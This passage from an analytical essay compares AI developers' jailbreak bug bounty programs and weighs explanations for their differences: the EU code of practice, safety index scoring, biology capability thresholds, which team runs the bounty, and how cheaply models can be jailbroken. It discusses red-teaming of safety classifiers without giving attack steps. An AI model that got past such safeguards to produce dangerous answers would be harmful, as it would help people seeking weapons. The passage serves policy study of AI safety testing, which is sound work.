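The dates also give the EU explanation little support. The final code came out on July 10, 2025, a week before OpenAI announced its first biology bounty. OpenAI could have anticipated the clause, because the drafting was a public process with over 1,000 participants. But Anthropic launched its first jailbreak bounty 11 months before the code came out, and the new AI bounty Google launched three months after the code still excluded jailbreaks.

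Part of the explanation may be that people who draft such texts take the word "bounty" from the security industry. According to HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, the company urged the drafters to include bug bounties along with other established security practices. HackerOne sells bounty services, so it had a commercial interest in the clause. Companies that already had a security bounty could take the word to mean that program and see no need for a new one.

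The promises probably made it easier for employees to argue for a jailbreak bounty within their company. Anthropic could present its program as something governments had asked for. Safety staff at Google could have made the same argument, but if any did, no public program has resulted.

### Public scoring

Outside critics have also tried to influence the companies by comparing them. *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), an indicator in the AI Safety Index, compared seven developers on whether they had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. Only Anthropic had such a bounty. Google's bug bounty excluded jailbreaks, and Meta's covered only privacy and security. OpenAI was listed as having an early-access program for safety researchers from December 2024, but it had announced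 no payments for it. Nothing was listed for xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

*Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) announced the index on July 17, 2025. OpenAI announced its first biology bounty the same day, so OpenAI's entry in the index was out of date almost immediately. The bounty cannot have been a response to the published scores. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT agent that day, which is a much simpler explanation for the timing than the possibility that it knew a comparison was coming.

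The Future of Life Institute wants its *AI Safety Index* (2026) to create "reputational pressure". That pressure has had no visible effect on bounties. Google launched its new program less than three months after the 2025 index but did not add jailbreaks to its scope. Meta's rules still limit language-model reports to privacy and security issues, and xAI's policy still told people to report jailbreaks by email as it neared its expiry date in 2026.

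Of the seven companies, only Amazon has started paying bounties for jailbreaks that produce dangerous answers since OpenAI did, and the institute did not rate Amazon in either summer's index. A single indicator among many is a weak incentive in any case, because a company can often find a cheaper way to raise its overall grade.

### Biology thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's own safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for CBRN weapons if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use them. Anthropic must then make its safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question".

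A company that makes such a promise needs evidence that people who try hard to get past the safeguards will fail, and paying people to try is an obvious way to get it. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic counts the bounty toward four of the requirements for the stronger safeguards: layered defenses, red-teaming, monitoring and coverage of models that run on other companies' platforms. Before the safeguards were in force, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* had already presented the bounty as a way to stress-test them.

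The dates at Anthropic and OpenAI fit this explanation well. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards and moved its bounty to that model. It had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, and as a precaution treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry under its own framework. OpenAI opened applications for its first jailbreak bounty the same day.

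Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty fits this pattern less well, because it came nine months before Opus 4. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it still considered that model far enough below the CBRN threshold not to need the stronger safeguards. Anthropic used the 2024 bounty to test classifiers it was building for models it expected to have later. A threshold can therefore lead a company to offer a bounty well before any of its models reaches that threshold, if the company expects one to.

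In July 2025, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) described how Amazon had evaluated Nova Premier, then its most capable multimodal model, against the release thresholds in its safety framework. The evaluation covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, using automated tests, expert red-teaming and studies of how much the model could help people in these areas. Four months later Amazon opened its private bounty, which covers CBRN weapons and cybersecurity. The sequence suggests that the same concerns informed the evaluation and the bounty, although Amazon did not mention the thresholds when it announced the bounty.

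The main problem for this explanation is Google, which has a framework much like the others, with thresholds it calls critical capability levels. On September 22, 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches such a level, as a normal part of development. Google therefore had safeguards it could have tested with a bounty, but the AI Vulnerability Reward Program it launched two weeks later excluded jailbreaks.

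It is less clear when, or whether, Google considered any of its models to have reached its biology threshold. In July 2026 it told Axios that it would hold back a model that was reaching a critical level without appropriate safeguards (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). That statement leaves open whether any model had reached the level with safeguards in place. If none had, Google may have felt less urgency than Anthropic and OpenAI. But Anthropic paid for jailbreaks long before any of its models reached its own threshold, so this would not fully explain Google's choice.

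By mid-2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had put strong safeguards on their models' hacking abilities. Yet Anthropic's open program for cyber jailbreaks pays nothing, and every jailbreak bounty round OpenAI has announced concerns biology or chemistry. A dangerous ability alone is evidently not enough to make a company offer a public bounty. Testing jailbreaks with a short list of questions works better for biological weapons than for hacking, which probably influenced both companies.

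No company appears to have made a bounty a strict requirement of its framework. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the 2026 forum post that called the existing programs too narrow, suggests that companies could use these frameworks, which some call scaling policies, to set the size of rewards and the flaws they cover. Rewards might then rise automatically when a model became more dangerous, and a company would have to explain publicly why it had no bounty at a given level.

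### Who runs the bounty

Which team set the rules helps explain the remaining differences. A security team that already runs a bounty has procedures for checking whether a flaw is real, whom it harms and whether engineers have fixed it. When its company releases a chatbot, the easiest course is to add the chatbot to the list of products and keep the same procedures. A team that builds safety classifiers, however, needs skilled people to attack them and try to get dangerous answers past them.

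Microsoft announced its Bing bounty as an expansion of the Microsoft Security Response Center's existing programs (Miyashita, 2023). Researchers submit reports through the center's usual portal, and rewards still depend on categories such as code injection and cross-site scripting. Meta also extended a bounty it had run for years.

Anthropic's 2024 round matches the second description. It targeted the classifiers, and the company used the results to design their successors. According to Anthropic's May 2025 report, the bounty also has two continuing uses: regularly measuring how well the classifiers work and providing data on how quickly the company can block a new jailbreak. Both uses are possible even if jailbreaks are not discrete bugs with a final fix, which was OpenAI's original reason for not paying for them.

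Amazon combined the two. Its announcement quotes both Rohit Prasad, who led its work on artificial general intelligence, and Hudson Thrift, the head of information security for Amazon's stores. Amazon's established bug bounty hosted the opening event, where university teams that had competed on AI safety worked with professional security researchers. The scope is also mixed, covering both jailbreaks that have a "security impact" and model responses that help with CBRN weapons. This is probably the best evidence for the organizational explanation, because the unusual scope so closely matches the people involved.

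OpenAI uses both approaches. It has separate safety and security bounty teams, and both of their public programs exclude jailbreaks. The biology rounds are a private program with different rules and their own application process, platform and test. OpenAI started them without abandoning its 2023 position on jailbreaks or changing its public programs.

The organizational explanation can fit almost any outcome after the fact. If Google opened a jailbreak bounty tomorrow, one could say that its classifier team had asked for one. Evidence from inside the companies, such as who proposed each program and who paid for it, would make the explanation more convincing. It also does not explain why Google's safety teams have not obtained a private bounty of their own, which OpenAI's biology program shows is possible.

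The strength of developers' safeguards may partly explain the difference, because a jailbreak bounty is affordable only if few people can win it. Anthropic's 2024 result was consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.6%. With 100 similar participants and a $25,000 reward for each winner, the expected cost would be at most about $40,000. FAR.AI estimated in July 2026 that an attacker could jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. If all 100 participants could do that, the same rewards would cost $2.5 million. A company could limit the cost by paying only the first winner, as OpenAI did in its early rounds, but it would still pay $25,000 to confirm a weakness it could find for less than $300.

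This cannot have been Google's original reason, because the company excluded jailbreaks in 2023, long before FAR.AI's tests. Causation may also run the other way, since Anthropic's classifiers are probably stronger partly because people were paid to attack them. Still, a developer with weak safeguards would do better to strengthen them before offering large rewards.

Meta has a further reason to be cautious about jailbreak bounties. It has released the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download them, run them without outside filters and retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests. Paying for jailbreak reports would do little to protect such models. This reasoning does not apply to the Meta AI website, because Meta runs the site itself and could block a reported jailbreak there.

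Microsoft built Copilot partly on models it did not develop. It can put filters around them, but it tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. OpenAI's public programs exclude jailbreaks, and its private program accepts only selected participants and covers OpenAI's own products. Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak while using Copilot could therefore report it to both companies and receive no reward.
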